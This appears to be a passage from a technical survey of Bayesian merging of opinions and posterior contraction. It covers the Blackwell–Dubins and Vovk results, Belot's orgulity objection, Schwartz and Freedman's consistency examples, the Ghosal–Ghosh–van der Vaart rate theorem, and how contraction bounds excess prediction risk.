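What happens if two people agree on which finite records are possible but not on every infinite event? Nielsen and Stewart answer with what they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any distribution P can be split as

P = δ × Pₐ + (1 − δ) × Pₛ

where Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, Pₛ and Q are mutually singular, and δ is between 0 and 1. The law states that P gives probability δ to the two forecasts merging and probability 1 − δ to their distance tending to 1. P gives probability zero to everything else, such as the distance settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever. If δ = 1, this is the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

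This is because the data can be generated by first choosing Pₐ with probability δ or Pₛ with probability 1 − δ, and then drawing from the chosen distribution. In the first case the original theorem applies. In the second, some event has probability one under Pₛ and zero under Q, so the distance tends to 1, as in Vovk's one-in-a-million example.

Polarization in this sense may or may not matter for prediction. Let P be the learner from the previous example who gives probability one half to a bias of exactly 0.65, and Q the one with the uniform prior. Here δ is one half. After 390 heads in 600 flips, the distance between them is 0.95 and they are well on the way to polarizing, but their forecasts for the next flip differ by only 0.0005. Now suppose P instead gives that half of the prior to the hypothesis that heads and tails strictly alternate. δ is still one half. If the flips do alternate,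 P soon becomes nearly certain of each one, while Q's forecast stays close to 0.5 forever. The law applies equally to both cases because total variation over the infinite future does not distinguish them.

Nielsen and Stewart also discuss Earman's suggestion that shared judgments about what is impossible help define a scientific community. If so, members of one community would satisfy absolute continuity by definition. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to begging the question, since whether real scientists share such judgments is an empirical matter.

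### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

Belot objects to how confident these theorems require Bayesians to be. A standard theorem implies that a Bayesian whose evidence will eventually settle a question must give probability one to converging to the right answer. This confidence seems reasonable for the bias of a coin, since a learner with a sensible prior does converge whatever the bias.

In Belot's harder example, a learner sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must judge whether it is the binary expansion of a rational number, meaning that it eventually repeats. No finite record settles this. A learner is open-minded if, after any finite record, some continuation would raise their probability of "rational" above 0.9 and another would lower it below 0.1. Someone choosing the digits could alternate between these continuations and make the learner's opinion swing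 back and forth forever. Belot shows that failure is the typical outcome for open-minded learners, yet they give it probability zero, as they do for the coin.

"Typical" has a topological meaning here. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite record can be extended to a longer finite record that no sequence in the set begins with. A set is *meagre* if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Belot treats meagre sets as negligibly small, and a typical sequence is one outside such a set.

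Belot lists five published replies to *Bayesian Orgulity*. Brian Weatherson's reply proposes that rational modesty requires imprecise probabilities. Another gives up countable additivity, the requirement on infinite lists of events discussed at the end of the previous section. Bayesians who reject that requirement may rationally doubt, even to an extreme degree, that they will converge to the truth.

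Jessi Cisewski and colleagues make a third reply, which uses Belot's topological standard against him. The set of coin sequences in which the share of heads settles at some limit is itself meagre, because any finite record of tosses can continue with a long run of heads followed by a much longer run of tails. So by this standard, the typical sequence has no long-run share of heads. Anyone who let topological size guide their beliefs would have to hold extreme opinions about frequencies before seeing any data. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) argue that Cisewski and colleagues attribute to Belot conditions that are too strong and that he doesn't endorse, and that a more compelling version of the argument survives.

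Whether or not the topology is a good guide, a learner is equally certain of success in the coin problem and the rational-number problem that Belot compares, so that certainty is no evidence about which kind of problem the learner faces.

### Forecasters without a true distribution

The results so far assume either a true process or a person whose probabilities define "with probability one". Vovk's result about the gambler makes neither assumption. It says that either the two forecasts merge or the gambler's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit.

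The strategy in Vovk's proof uses the *affinity* H between the two forecasts, which is the sum over all outcomes of the square root of the product of their two probabilities. Affinity is 1 for identical forecasts and smaller otherwise. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second forecasters gave to the outcome that occurs. When H falls below some threshold, the gambler buys bets that multiply the fortune against the first forecaster by √(q/p)/H and the fortune against the second by √(p/q)/H. The product of these two factors is 1/H² whatever the outcome. So each round of serious disagreement raises the product of the two fortunes, and if such rounds never stop, at least one fortune is unbounded.

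For the two people certain that a coin's heads probability is 0.30 and 0.75 respectively, H is 0.893 for a single flip. After 100 flips, the gambler has multiplied the initial stake by at least 85,000 against at least one of them, however the coin lands. In *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2008), Vovk lists the advantages of this approach for one-step forecasts: the results hold for every individual sequence, some apply at finite sample sizes, and the gambler's strategy is explicit.

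Vovk also drops the assumption that people observe data with certainty, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who held that evidence is never certain. Merging can then fail even if both forecasters do well. If neither ever changes their forecast, the gambler wins nothing, however different the forecasts are. Vovk restores the result by adding the condition that the two forecasts converge on every finite sequence of observations. If the gambler also discredits neither forecaster, the forecasts converge in total variation.

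The gambler's fortune also measures how much it matters that a learner with a continuous prior fails to merge with the truth. Suppose the learner has a uniform prior, the coin's bias is 0.65, and the gambler knows this bias and bets accordingly. Starting from one unit of play money, the gambler's fortune is the true probability of the observed flips divided by the probability the learner gave them. If exactly 65% of the flips are heads, the fortune is about 20 after 600 flips and about 840 after a million. It grows without limit, so the learner is eventually discredited, but the growth is only in proportion to the square root of the number of flips.

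## What did Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart prove?

A learner with a Beta prior never fully merges with the true coin over the infinite future, but the posterior does concentrate around the coin's true bias. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart proved a theorem about this kind of concentration. It gives conditions under which nearly all the posterior probability ends up close to P0, and a rate at which that distance can shrink. They wrote it for infinite-dimensional models, which no fixed, finite list of numbers can describe, such as the set of all smooth densities on an interval. Earlier work had shown that a reasonable-looking prior can lead to the wrong answer in such models.

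### The gap in Doob's theorem

Miller gives a full proof of Doob's consistency theorem. The main idea is that, as data arrive, the posterior probability of any region of parameter values is a martingale, so it converges to the region's probability given the entire infinite sequence. The frequencies of events in that sequence determine the distribution and, if different parameters give different distributions, the parameter too. The limit is therefore 1 if the region contains the true parameter and 0 otherwise. Because this argument treats the parameter as a random draw from the prior, consistency can fail on a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, points out that these exceptions matter when the parameter is fixed and the prior is only a convenient way to calculate estimates.

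Schwartz (1965), in *On Bayes Procedures*, gives a simple exception. A parameter θ has a uniform prior on [1, 2). The observations are uniform between 0 and 1 if θ = 1, and between 0 and 2/θ if θ is larger. If the true value is θ = 1, all observations fall below 1, and the likelihood for larger θ after n observations is (θ/2)ⁿ, which is highest near θ = 2. The posterior mean is 1.83 after ten observations and tends to 2 as n grows.

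The learner still forecasts well. When θ is near 2, observations fall between 0 and barely more than 1, and after ten observations the learner gives the next one only an 8% chance of exceeding 1. The failure disappears if we measure the distance between distributions instead of between parameters.

### Priors that lead to the wrong distribution

Other failures affect the forecasts too. Suppose the data are positive integers, and the true probability of k is 1/2ᵏ. A learner gives prior probability one half to each of two models. Model A is the true distribution except that it rules out the number 20. Model B gives k probability 2/3ᵏ. After a thousand observations the learner is almost certain of A and predicts almost perfectly. But 20 comes up about once in a million draws. When it does, A's likelihood drops to zero and the learner becomes permanently certain of B, which is at a total variation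 distance of 1/6 from the true distribution.

Freedman used priors like this one to prove a much more general result in 1965, which Kleijn works through. For distributions on the positive integers, the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a meagre set, which is small in the topological sense that Belot used. For a typical pair, the posterior never settles, and its expected mass in any given region keeps returning arbitrarily close to one. Freedman's 1963 paper had already constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth but whose posterior concentrates on a wrong distribution. This happens because the prior weights fall very quickly along a sequence of models approaching the truth. If the weights fall more slowly, the posterior can be consistent.

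According to Kleijn, such examples created a widespread conviction that Bayesian methods were unfit for frequentist purposes, at least in infinite-dimensional models. Yet by the time Freedman's 1965 result appeared, Schwartz had already found a way to rule such failures out. Schwartz, who died while the paper was in press, proved that the posterior is consistent at a particular P0 if two conditions hold:

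- For every neighbourhood of P0, some sequence of statistical tests distinguishes P0 from all the models outside it, with both error probabilities tending to zero.
- For every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the models whose KL divergence from P0 is less than δ.

The learner with models A and B violates the second condition. Model A is within one millionth of the truth in total variation, but its KL divergence is infinite because it assigns probability zero to an event that can happen. Model B's KL divergence is 0.118, so the prior puts no probability on KL divergences below 0.118.

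Failures also occur with priors that statisticians use in practice. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, found that the Dirichlet process, a standard prior over unknown distributions, can give inconsistent estimates of the centre of a set of measurements when the distribution of the errors is unknown. In the published discussion of the paper, Andrew Barron attributed the inconsistency to the probability that this prior assigns to the data, which is exponentially smaller than the probability under any model of independent draws.

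Small changes to a prior can also matter. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that a consistent prior for distributions on the integers may become inconsistent when mixed with a point mass on a single distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1998), in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*, predict a noisy number from a list of yes-or-no attributes. Their prior combines priors for different values of k, each on functions that depend on only the first k attributes. If these priors are normal, the estimates are consistent whatever the true function is, but if they are flat, "inconsistency is the rule".

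### The theorem

Schwartz's theorem covers a fixed neighbourhood of P0. Ghosal and colleagues let the neighbourhood shrink as the sample grows, so they need quantitative versions of both of Schwartz's conditions.

The first concerns the size of the model class. Let D(ε, 𝒫) be the largest number of models in a class 𝒫 such that every two are at least ε apart, in Hellinger or total variation distance. Its logarithm is essentially the metric entropy, since D(ε, 𝒫) is at least the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class and at most the number of radius ε/2.

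The second concerns the prior near the truth. Let B(ε) be the set of models P that satisfy both

KL divergence from P0 to P ≤ ε²

P0-average of (ln p/p₀)² ≤ ε²

where p and p₀ are the densities of P and P0. The observations are independent draws from P0, and the prior may change with n.

Theorem 2.1 of the paper then says the following. Take radii εₙ with εₙ → 0 and nεₙ² → ∞. Suppose that for some constant C > 0 and some subsets 𝒫ₙ of the model class:

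1. Entropy: ln D(εₙ, 𝒫ₙ) ≤ nεₙ²
2. Sieve: the prior probability outside 𝒫ₙ is at most exp(−(C + 4)nεₙ²)
3. Prior mass: the prior probability of B(εₙ) is at least exp(−Cnεₙ²)

Then, for sufficiently large M, the posterior probability of all models at distance Mεₙ or more from P0 tends to zero in probability under P0.

If n = 1,000, εₙ = 0.1 and C = 1, then nεₙ² = 10. The entropy condition then allows at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, models that are 0.1 apart. The prior must give B(0.1) a probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, and everything outside 𝒫ₙ a probability of at most e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²².

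### What each condition forbids

The entropy condition rules out model classes that are too rich for the amount of data. If a class contains many more than exp(nεₙ²) distinguishable models, one that is far from the truth may fit the data well by chance. Lucien Birgé and Lucien Le Cam showed that, under further assumptions, the smallest radius meeting this condition gives the best rate any estimation method can achieve.

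The sieve condition allows a prior to cover a class with infinite entropy, provided that the prior gives exponentially small probability to the part outside 𝒫ₙ. If the whole class satisfies the entropy condition, we can take 𝒫ₙ to be that class, and the sieve condition then holds.

The prior mass condition requires the prior to assign probability of at least exp(−Cnεₙ²) to a shrinking neighbourhood of the truth, so positive probability alone is no longer enough. Models like A, which rule out a possible observation, don't count towards this probability, however close they are to the truth in total variation. If a class needs exp(nεₙ²) balls to cover it and the prior spreads its probability evenly over them, each ball gets about exp(−nεₙ²), which is roughly what the condition requires. Ghosal and colleagues interpret the condition as requiring the prior to be "uniformly spread", but note that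 truly uniform priors do not exist in infinite dimensions.

If either the entropy condition or the prior mass condition holds for one sequence of radii, it also holds for any larger one. The condition that requires the larger radius therefore determines the theorem's rate. A prior that puts too little mass near the true distribution can slow the posterior's contraction even when the class is small enough to learn quickly.

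These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn gives a counterexample in which the density is positive only on an interval of length 1 whose position is unknown. The KL divergence between any two different positions is infinite, because under each position some observations are possible that are impossible under the other. So no prior can satisfy Schwartz's second condition, yet the posterior is consistent. Kleijn notes that similar counterexamples exist for the prior mass condition of the 2000 theorem.

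### How the proof works

For each model P, let Rₙ(P) be the probability density of the n observations under P, divided by their density under P0. The posterior probability of a set of models is the prior-weighted integral of Rₙ over that set, divided by the same integral over all models.

If the coin's true bias is 0.65 and 1,000 flips give 650 heads, Rₙ is e⁻⁵·³, or about 0.005, for a model with bias 0.60, and e⁻⁸¹ for a model with bias 0.45. Because Rₙ shrinks exponentially with n for bad models, the posterior concentrates near the truth unless the prior gives good models exponentially small probability, or there are so many bad models that some fit the data well by chance. The proof rules out these two possibilities separately.

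Lemma 8.1 shows that the denominator, the integral over all models, is not too small. The proof uses only the models in B(εₙ), weighted by the prior. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so it is enough to bound the average of ln Rₙ from below. That average is a sum of n independent terms, and the two limits in the definition of B(εₙ) ensure that its expectation is at least −nεₙ² and its variance is at most nεₙ². By Chebyshev's inequality, it falls below −2nεₙ² with probability at most 1/(nεₙ²). Otherwise, the denominator is at least exp(−2nεₙ²) times the prior probability of B(εₙ), and hence at least exp(−(C + 2)nεₙ²).

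For the numerator we need a test, which is a rule for deciding from the n observations whether to reject P0. Le Cam and Birgé showed that if a ball of models is centred at distance d from P0 and has radius less than d/2, a test can distinguish P0 from the models in the ball with both error probabilities at most exp(−Knd²), for a constant K. We divide the models farther than Mεₙ from P0 into successive shells around P0, and the entropy condition guarantees that at most exp(nεₙ²) such balls cover each shell. The combined test rejects P0 if any of the individual tests does. Its probability of wrongly rejecting P0 is roughly exp(nεₙ²) × exp(−KM²nεₙ²), which tends to zero if M is large enough.

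**The numerator.** If the combined test rejects P0, the posterior could put all its mass far from P0, but the probability of rejection tends to zero. Suppose the test doesn't reject. For a model P in 𝒫ₙ that is far from P0, the average of Rₙ(P) under P0, taken over the data sets that the test doesn't reject, is the probability under P that the test doesn't reject. This is at most exp(−KM²nεₙ²), because the test is good at detecting P. The models outside 𝒫ₙ contribute at most their prior probability, which the sieve condition limits. For large enough M, the expected numerator is therefore at most 2 exp(−(C + 4)nεₙ²).

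Dividing by the lower bound on the denominator gives

2 exp(−(C + 4)nεₙ²) / exp(−(C + 2)nεₙ²) = 2 exp(−2nεₙ²)

which tends to zero. The weakest link is the denominator. When nεₙ² is 10, the quotient is only 4 × 10⁻⁹, but the exceptional case in Lemma 8.1 may have a probability as high as 0.1.

### Rates for smooth and monotone densities

We find a rate by counting the models in a class and solving for the radius ε. Take functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. Cut the interval into 1/ε pieces of length ε. Over each piece the function rises or falls by at most ε, so a staircase that goes up by ε, goes down by ε or stays level at each step can follow it to within a small multiple of ε. From a given starting height there are 3^(1/ε) such staircases, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to 1/ε. Setting 1/ε equal to nε² gives ε = n^(−1/3).

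Smoother functions need fewer pieces. A function is *α-smooth*, for a whole number α, if its first α − 1 derivatives exist and the last of them has a bounded slope. There is a similar definition for fractional α. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov showed that the metric entropy of such a class is at most a multiple of (1/ε)^(1/α). Suppose the square root of the true density is α-smooth, with a fixed limit on its size and derivatives. The entropy condition then balances when

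ε^(−1/α) = nε², so ε = n^(−α/(2α + 1))

For decreasing densities on an interval, with a fixed upper bound, the entropy is of order 1/ε without any smoothness assumption. The rate is again n^(−1/3).

| Class | Entropy grows like | Rate | Data needed to shrink the radius tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1/2 | 1/ε² | n^(−1/4) | 10,000 times as much |
| α = 1 | 1/ε | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
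| α = 2 | 1/√ε | n^(−2/5) | 316 times |
| Decreasing | 1/ε | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |

A prior must also satisfy the prior mass condition to achieve these rates, and Ghosal and colleagues construct one that does. For each n, they cover the class with pairs of lower and upper functions, so that every density lies between the two functions of some pair. They rescale the upper functions into densities and give each the same prior probability, then mix the resulting priors over all n. Using the upper functions avoids the problem with model A, because a density rescaled from a function above p₀ is positive wherever p₀ is.

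A second prior, closer to statistical practice, models the logarithm of the density as a chain of polynomial pieces. The number of pieces grows like n^(1/(2α + 1)), which for α = 1 is about 10 for 1,000 observations and 100 for a million. With fewer pieces the model could not approximate the true density closely enough, and with more it would have too many coefficients to estimate. This prior achieves the optimal rate even if the true density does not belong to the model at any n, but choosing the number of pieces requires knowing α.

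The Dirichlet prior does well on another problem in the paper, although it can fail for locating a centre. The aim is to learn the distribution of the time at which an event happens, when each observation shows only whether the event had happened by a random inspection time. The posterior contracts at the rate n^(−1/3) × (ln n)^(1/3), which is slower than the optimal n^(−1/3) only by a logarithmic factor. Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether this factor comes from the prior or from their estimate of how much mass the prior puts near the true distribution.

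These examples all concern densities on a line, and rates are much worse in high dimensions. In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) consider distributions of images that vary in 19 independent directions, an optimistic estimate for the ImageNet collection. With α = 2, the best worst-case rate in total variation is n^(−2/23), so reducing the error tenfold takes more than 10¹¹ times as much data. Image generators improve much faster than that in practice. Goyal and Póczos suggest that smoothness is the wrong description of real distributions, and assume instead that the true distribution is drawn from a known prior concentrated in sparse clusters. They use the framework of the 2000 paper and a bound on likelihood ratios to show that the average error can then shrink like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor.

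### Contraction with probability one

Theorem 2.1 gives convergence in probability, so at any large n the posterior is unlikely to put much probability far from the truth. Along a single infinite sequence of observations, however, it could still do so infinitely often, at ever rarer times. Theorem 2.2 rules this out under its conditions by showing that, with probability one, the posterior probability outside the ball of radius Mεₙ tends to zero along the sequence.

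This result requires a stricter prior mass condition, which replaces B(εₙ) with the set of models for which the squared Hellinger distance from P0, multiplied by the largest value of p₀/p, is at most εₙ². This controls the likelihood ratio everywhere, whereas Theorem 2.1 needed to control only averages. As a result, the failure probability of the denominator bound falls from 1/(nεₙ²) to exp(−Bnεₙ²) for some constant B > 0.

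For the rate n^(−1/3), nεₙ² is n^(1/3). The sum of 1/n^(1/3) over all n is infinite, while the sum of exp(−Bn^(1/3)) is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum occur only finitely often, so the bound always holds from some point on. Theorem 2.3 gives the same result when p₀/p is unbounded but stays below a function with a finite average under P0, though the rate is usually slightly slower.

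### A surplus logarithm

For the coin, the posterior contracts at rate 1/√n, but Theorem 2.1 gives only the slower rate of 1/√n times a logarithmic factor. Its entropy condition counts all distinguishable coins, and there are about 1.57/ε of them at Hellinger distance ε. The smallest radius that satisfies the condition is 0.058, or 1.8/√n, for 1,000 flips and 0.0025, or 2.5/√n, for a million, and the multiple of 1/√n keeps growing. The prior mass condition also fails at εₙ = 1/√n, because the prior probability of an interval of that width shrinks towards zero while exp(−Cnεₙ²) stays constant.

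Theorem 2.4 removes the logarithm by making both conditions local. The first now counts only models at a distance between ε and 2ε from P0, at a spacing of ε/2. For the coin, this count is about six, however small ε is. The second now limits the prior mass of each shell around the truth relative to that of B(εₙ), rather than requiring a minimum mass near the truth. The shell between jεₙ and 2jεₙ may have up to exp(Knεₙ²j²/2) times the mass of B(εₙ). For the coin, the actual ratio grows only in proportion to j, so radii εₙ that are a fixed multiple of 1/√n are large enough.

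The conclusion is very slightly weaker, because it replaces the fixed M with any sequence Mₙ that tends to infinity, however slowly. Ghosal and colleagues use the theorem to derive the rate 1/√n for regular models with any fixed, finite number of parameters and a prior density bounded away from zero and infinity. They also use it for the polynomial-pieces prior.

### Why a posterior cannot beat the best estimator

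Theorem 2.5 gives an estimate of P0 when the posterior contracts, meaning that the posterior probability outside the ball of radius εₙ around P0 tends to zero. The estimate is the centre of a ball of radius εₙ with as much posterior probability as possible. This ball has at least about as much probability as the ball around P0, which has nearly all of it. Two balls that each have more than half the probability must overlap, so the estimate is within 2εₙ of P0.

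A posterior therefore cannot contract faster than the best estimator converges. The best rate for estimating α-smooth densities is n^(−α/(2α + 1)), so no prior can do better across the whole class. A prior may still do better at particular densities, for example by giving one of them positive probability. The posterior predictive density usually converges at the same rate as the posterior.

### An independent result, and dependent data

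Shen and Wasserman reached similar conclusions independently in *Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions* (2001) and submitted their paper a month earlier. Their rates also depend on the size of the model class and on the prior probability near the truth. They measure size with *bracketing entropy*, which counts the pairs of lower and upper functions needed to enclose every density in the class. This lets them bound the likelihood ratios of all distant models at once, without constructing tests.

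In one example, they estimate a regression curve from noisy points. They write the curve as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, with independent normal priors on the coefficients. A prior that draws a number k at random and uses only the first k waves achieves the optimal rate. A prior on all infinitely many coefficients gives a slower rate in their calculations. Their theorem gives only upper bounds, so this doesn't prove that the posterior is slower, but they conjecture that it is. They also observe that a Bayes estimate can be optimal on average over the prior and still do worse than other methods at some true values, when the prior gives little probability to values near any particular truth.

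Both papers assume independent draws from one distribution. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) extends the theory to data that are dependent or come from different distributions. The proof of the 2000 theorem used independence mainly to obtain tests with exponentially small errors and to control the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. The 2007 theorem instead assumes that such tests exist and defines the neighbourhood of the truth through the likelihood of the whole data set, so the rest of the proof still applies.

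Tests must still be found for each kind of data. For Markov chains they exist if, roughly, the chain can soon reach the same places from any starting point. Controlling the variance also requires observations far apart in time to be nearly independent. Ghosal and van der Vaart also treat some Gaussian time series and several kinds of regression. In regression with fixed inputs, the observations are independent but each has its own distribution. The theorem then measures error by averaging the squared Hellinger distance over the n inputs in the sample, so a small value does not by itself guarantee a good prediction at a new input.

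## Does a contracting posterior mean a falling test error?

Contraction describes how a learner spreads probability over the candidate models. Test error depends on the learner's predictions. To make a prediction, the learner averages the models into a forecast and then chooses an action, such as guessing heads. Two inequalities, one for each step, connect contraction to test error.

### From the posterior to the forecast

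Suppose the posterior gives probability m to the models farther than r from P0 in Hellinger distance, and the rest to models within r. How far can the predictive distribution be from P0? Ghosal and colleagues answer this just after their Theorem 2.5. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions is 2 minus twice their affinity, the sum of √(p × p₀) over outcomes. The square root is a concave function, so the affinity of an average of models with P0 is at least the average of their affinities. The squared distance of the average is therefore at most the average squared distance. Models inside the ball contribute at most r² to that average, and models outside it at most 2 each, the largest possible value:

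h²(predictive, P0) ≤ r² + 2m

If r is 0.1 and m is 0.005, the predictive distribution is within √0.02, about 0.14, of the truth. If m is 0.05, the bound rises to 0.33, and almost all of it comes from the 5% of posterior mass outside the ball.

This inequality gives the predictive distribution the posterior's rate only if m shrinks at least as fast as r². Theorem 2.1 gives no rate for m, but under the conditions of Theorems 2.2 and 2.3, m shrinks exponentially in nεₙ², which is more than enough. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* obtains its risk bound for the predictive density in the same way, and proves that no estimator has a worst-case risk of smaller order over the same smoothness class.

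The forecast can be much better than the inequality suggests. Suppose a coin's true heads probability is 0.65 and the posterior is split equally between 0.55 and 0.75. Both models are about 0.1 from the truth in Hellinger distance, yet the predictive probability is exactly 0.65. So an accurate forecast does not show that the posterior has contracted. But accuracy and contraction can be linked in regression with Gaussian process priors, under which a function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Liu and Li (2020) show in *Equivalence of Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions and Bayes Estimators* that, for a general class of these priors, the posterior mean converges at a given rate if and only if the posterior contracts at that rate.

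### From the forecast to the excess risk

Take a loss that always lies between 0 and B, and a forecast within total variation distance t of the truth. The expected loss of any fixed action then differs by at most Bt between the two distributions. Let a be the best action according to the forecast and a* the best action under the truth, and write L̂ and L₀ for expected loss under the forecast and the truth. Then

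L₀(a) ≤ L̂(a) + Bt

L̂(a) ≤ L̂(a*)

L̂(a*) ≤ L₀(a*) + Bt

Chaining the three lines gives L₀(a) − L₀(a*) ≤ 2Bt. The left side is the excess risk.

Total variation distance is never larger than Hellinger distance, so a forecast at Hellinger distance 0.1 from the true distribution has an excess classification error of at most 0.2. The excess can come very close to this limit. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the forecast probability of heads is just under 0.5, the Hellinger distance is about 0.1. The learner guesses tails and has a test error of 0.6, of which 0.4 is irreducible. If the irreducible error were 0.01, the bound would allow a test error of up to 0.21.

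The excess is often far smaller. The optimist's forecast of 0.79 for the 0.65 coin had a total variation distance of 0.14 from the truth, which allows an excess of 0.28, but the actual excess was zero. Even a badly wrong action may add little expected error. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability 0.51 and 1 with probability 0.49, and the forecast reverses these probabilities. The median minimizes expected absolute error, so the learner predicts 1 instead of 0. This is the largest mistake possible, but it raises the expected error only from 0.49 to 0.51.

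Most machine learning predicts a label from an input, such as a diagnosis from a scan. The argument then applies at each input separately, and t becomes the average total variation distance over inputs. For two classes, this average is the average absolute error in the class probability. *Hierarchical Besov-Laplace priors for spatially inhomogeneous binary classification* (2025) shows that it also equals the total variation distance between the joint distributions of inputs and labels, provided both have the same distribution of inputs. *Posterior Contraction for Sparse Neural Networks in Besov Spaces with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2025) has a similar inequality for individual models: a classifier's excess error is at most twice the root-mean-square error of its class probabilities. If the posterior contracts in that distance, the excess classification error therefore shrinks too. The paper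 leaves for future work whether faster rates hold under Tsybakov's margin condition. This condition limits how often the true class probability is close to one half, where small errors in the forecast can change the guess.

If the models also describe how inputs are distributed, a new input is evidence about which model is right. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, study transformers pretrained on simulated datasets to approximate a posterior predictive distribution. This distribution can depend on whether the posterior uses the new input as well as the observed data. The two versions may differ when there are few data, but for both, the average total variation error over inputs is at most twice the posterior-weighted average distance between the models' joint distributions and the true one. If the posterior concentrates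 at the truth, both errors tend to zero.

The two steps combine most simply in total variation, which is itself convex, so no squares are needed. Models inside the ball are within r of the truth, and models outside it are at distance at most 1, so t ≤ r + m and

excess risk ≤ 2B(r + m)

With r = 0.1 and m = 0.005, the excess classification error is at most 0.21. If the posterior contracts, r can shrink to zero while m still tends to zero in probability. So for bounded losses and new data from the training distribution, contraction implies that excess risk tends to zero. Its average over training sets also tends to zero, because the training sets on which m stays large become increasingly rare and the excess risk on each is at most B.

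### Losses without an upper limit

Log loss is unbounded, so it has no such B. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.01 and the forecast gives it probability zero. The Hellinger distance is only 0.10 and the total variation distance 0.01, but the expected log loss is infinite.

Ghosal and colleagues quote an inequality that shows what else is needed:

KL divergence ≤ 2h² × (1 + ln R)

where R is the largest value of p₀/p, the true probability of an outcome divided by its forecast probability. If the forecast gives the rare outcome a probability of 0.00001 instead of zero, R is 1,000 and the inequality limits the excess log loss to 0.15. The actual excess is 0.06. A second inequality, with larger constants, requires only that the average of p₀/p under the truth be finite. The coin learners with Beta priors never forecast a probability of zero, so their log loss is always finite.

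Other learners can enforce a minimum. *Adaptive Bayesian Estimation of Conditional Densities Based on Orthogonal Polynomials* mixes a share n⁻³ of a fixed reference distribution into candidate densities to handle true densities that touch zero. If all candidates include this share and the true density is at most K times the reference density, R is at most Kn³. Its logarithm then grows no faster than 3 ln n, while h² falls like a power of n, so the excess log loss also tends to zero.

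A small Hellinger distance also doesn't guarantee a small squared error in regression. Suppose labels equal a function of the input plus normal noise with variance 1. If the learner's function is off by d at some input, the squared Hellinger distance between the two label distributions there is 2(1 − exp(−d²/8)). This is 0.24 for d = 1 and almost 2, the maximum, for d = 10. Suppose the learner's function is right except on 0.5% of inputs. However large the error on those inputs, the overall Hellinger distance is at most 0.1. But the excess squared error is 0.5 if the function is off by 10 there, and 5,000 if it is off by 1,000.

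A known bound on the functions solves this. If both the true function and the learner's stay between −M and M, a calculation by Rosa (2025), in *L^2-posterior contraction rates for Gaussian process and random series priors*, limits the squared error to a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance h². At Hellinger distance 0.1 and noise variance 1, the limit is 0.05 for M = 1 and 2 for M = 10. Halving the Hellinger distance divides this limit by four but only halves the bound on classification error.

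Without a bound on the functions, the convexity step fails too. If 0.1% of the posterior mass is on functions that are off by 1,000 in the same direction, they alone shift the posterior mean by 1. The mean may also not exist. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, describe this for neural networks whose weights have Cauchy priors, which produce enormous values so often that they have no mean. If a unit outputs zero at every training input, the data may not constrain its outgoing weight, and the posterior mean at a new input that activates the unit may not be finite. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by clipping the networks' outputs, and leave open whether their posterior contracts in squared error without clipping.

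Clipping is not always necessary. *A Theoretical Framework for Bayesian Nonparametric Regression* (Xie, Jin and Xu, 2017) proves contraction in average squared error without assuming bounded functions. According to Rosa, its assumptions exclude functions whose smoothness is at most half the number of input dimensions. Rosa removes this restriction for certain Gaussian processes and for priors defined as random sums of fixed basis functions.

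Part of the difficulty is that some contraction theorems, like the one for fixed inputs at the end of the previous section, measure error only at the training inputs. For the random sums, Rosa shows that the average squared errors at the training inputs and at new inputs are within a constant factor of each other for all functions built from roughly n/ln n basis functions. Rosa also requires the posterior to make the remaining terms negligible.

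### Inputs that training rarely produced

The distances in these theorems weight each input by how likely it is under the training distribution. This is harmless if new inputs come from the same distribution. Under *covariate shift*, the input distribution changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) therefore weights inputs by the new distribution when measuring error.

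Suppose 0.5% of the images used to train a road-sign classifier show snow, and the classifier's forecasts are completely wrong on those images and perfect on the rest. The Hellinger distance is then 0.1, and the excess error on new images from the same source is at most 0.005. In a country where half the images show snow, the excess error could be 0.5.

If no kind of input is more than C times as common after the shift as in training, the squared Hellinger distance grows by at most a factor of C. Here C is 100, so the squared distance could rise from 0.01 to 1. Because C is fixed, a distance that tends to zero under the training distribution still tends to zero after the shift. The limit result of Kobialka and colleagues holds under a weaker condition, that the distribution of new inputs is absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution.

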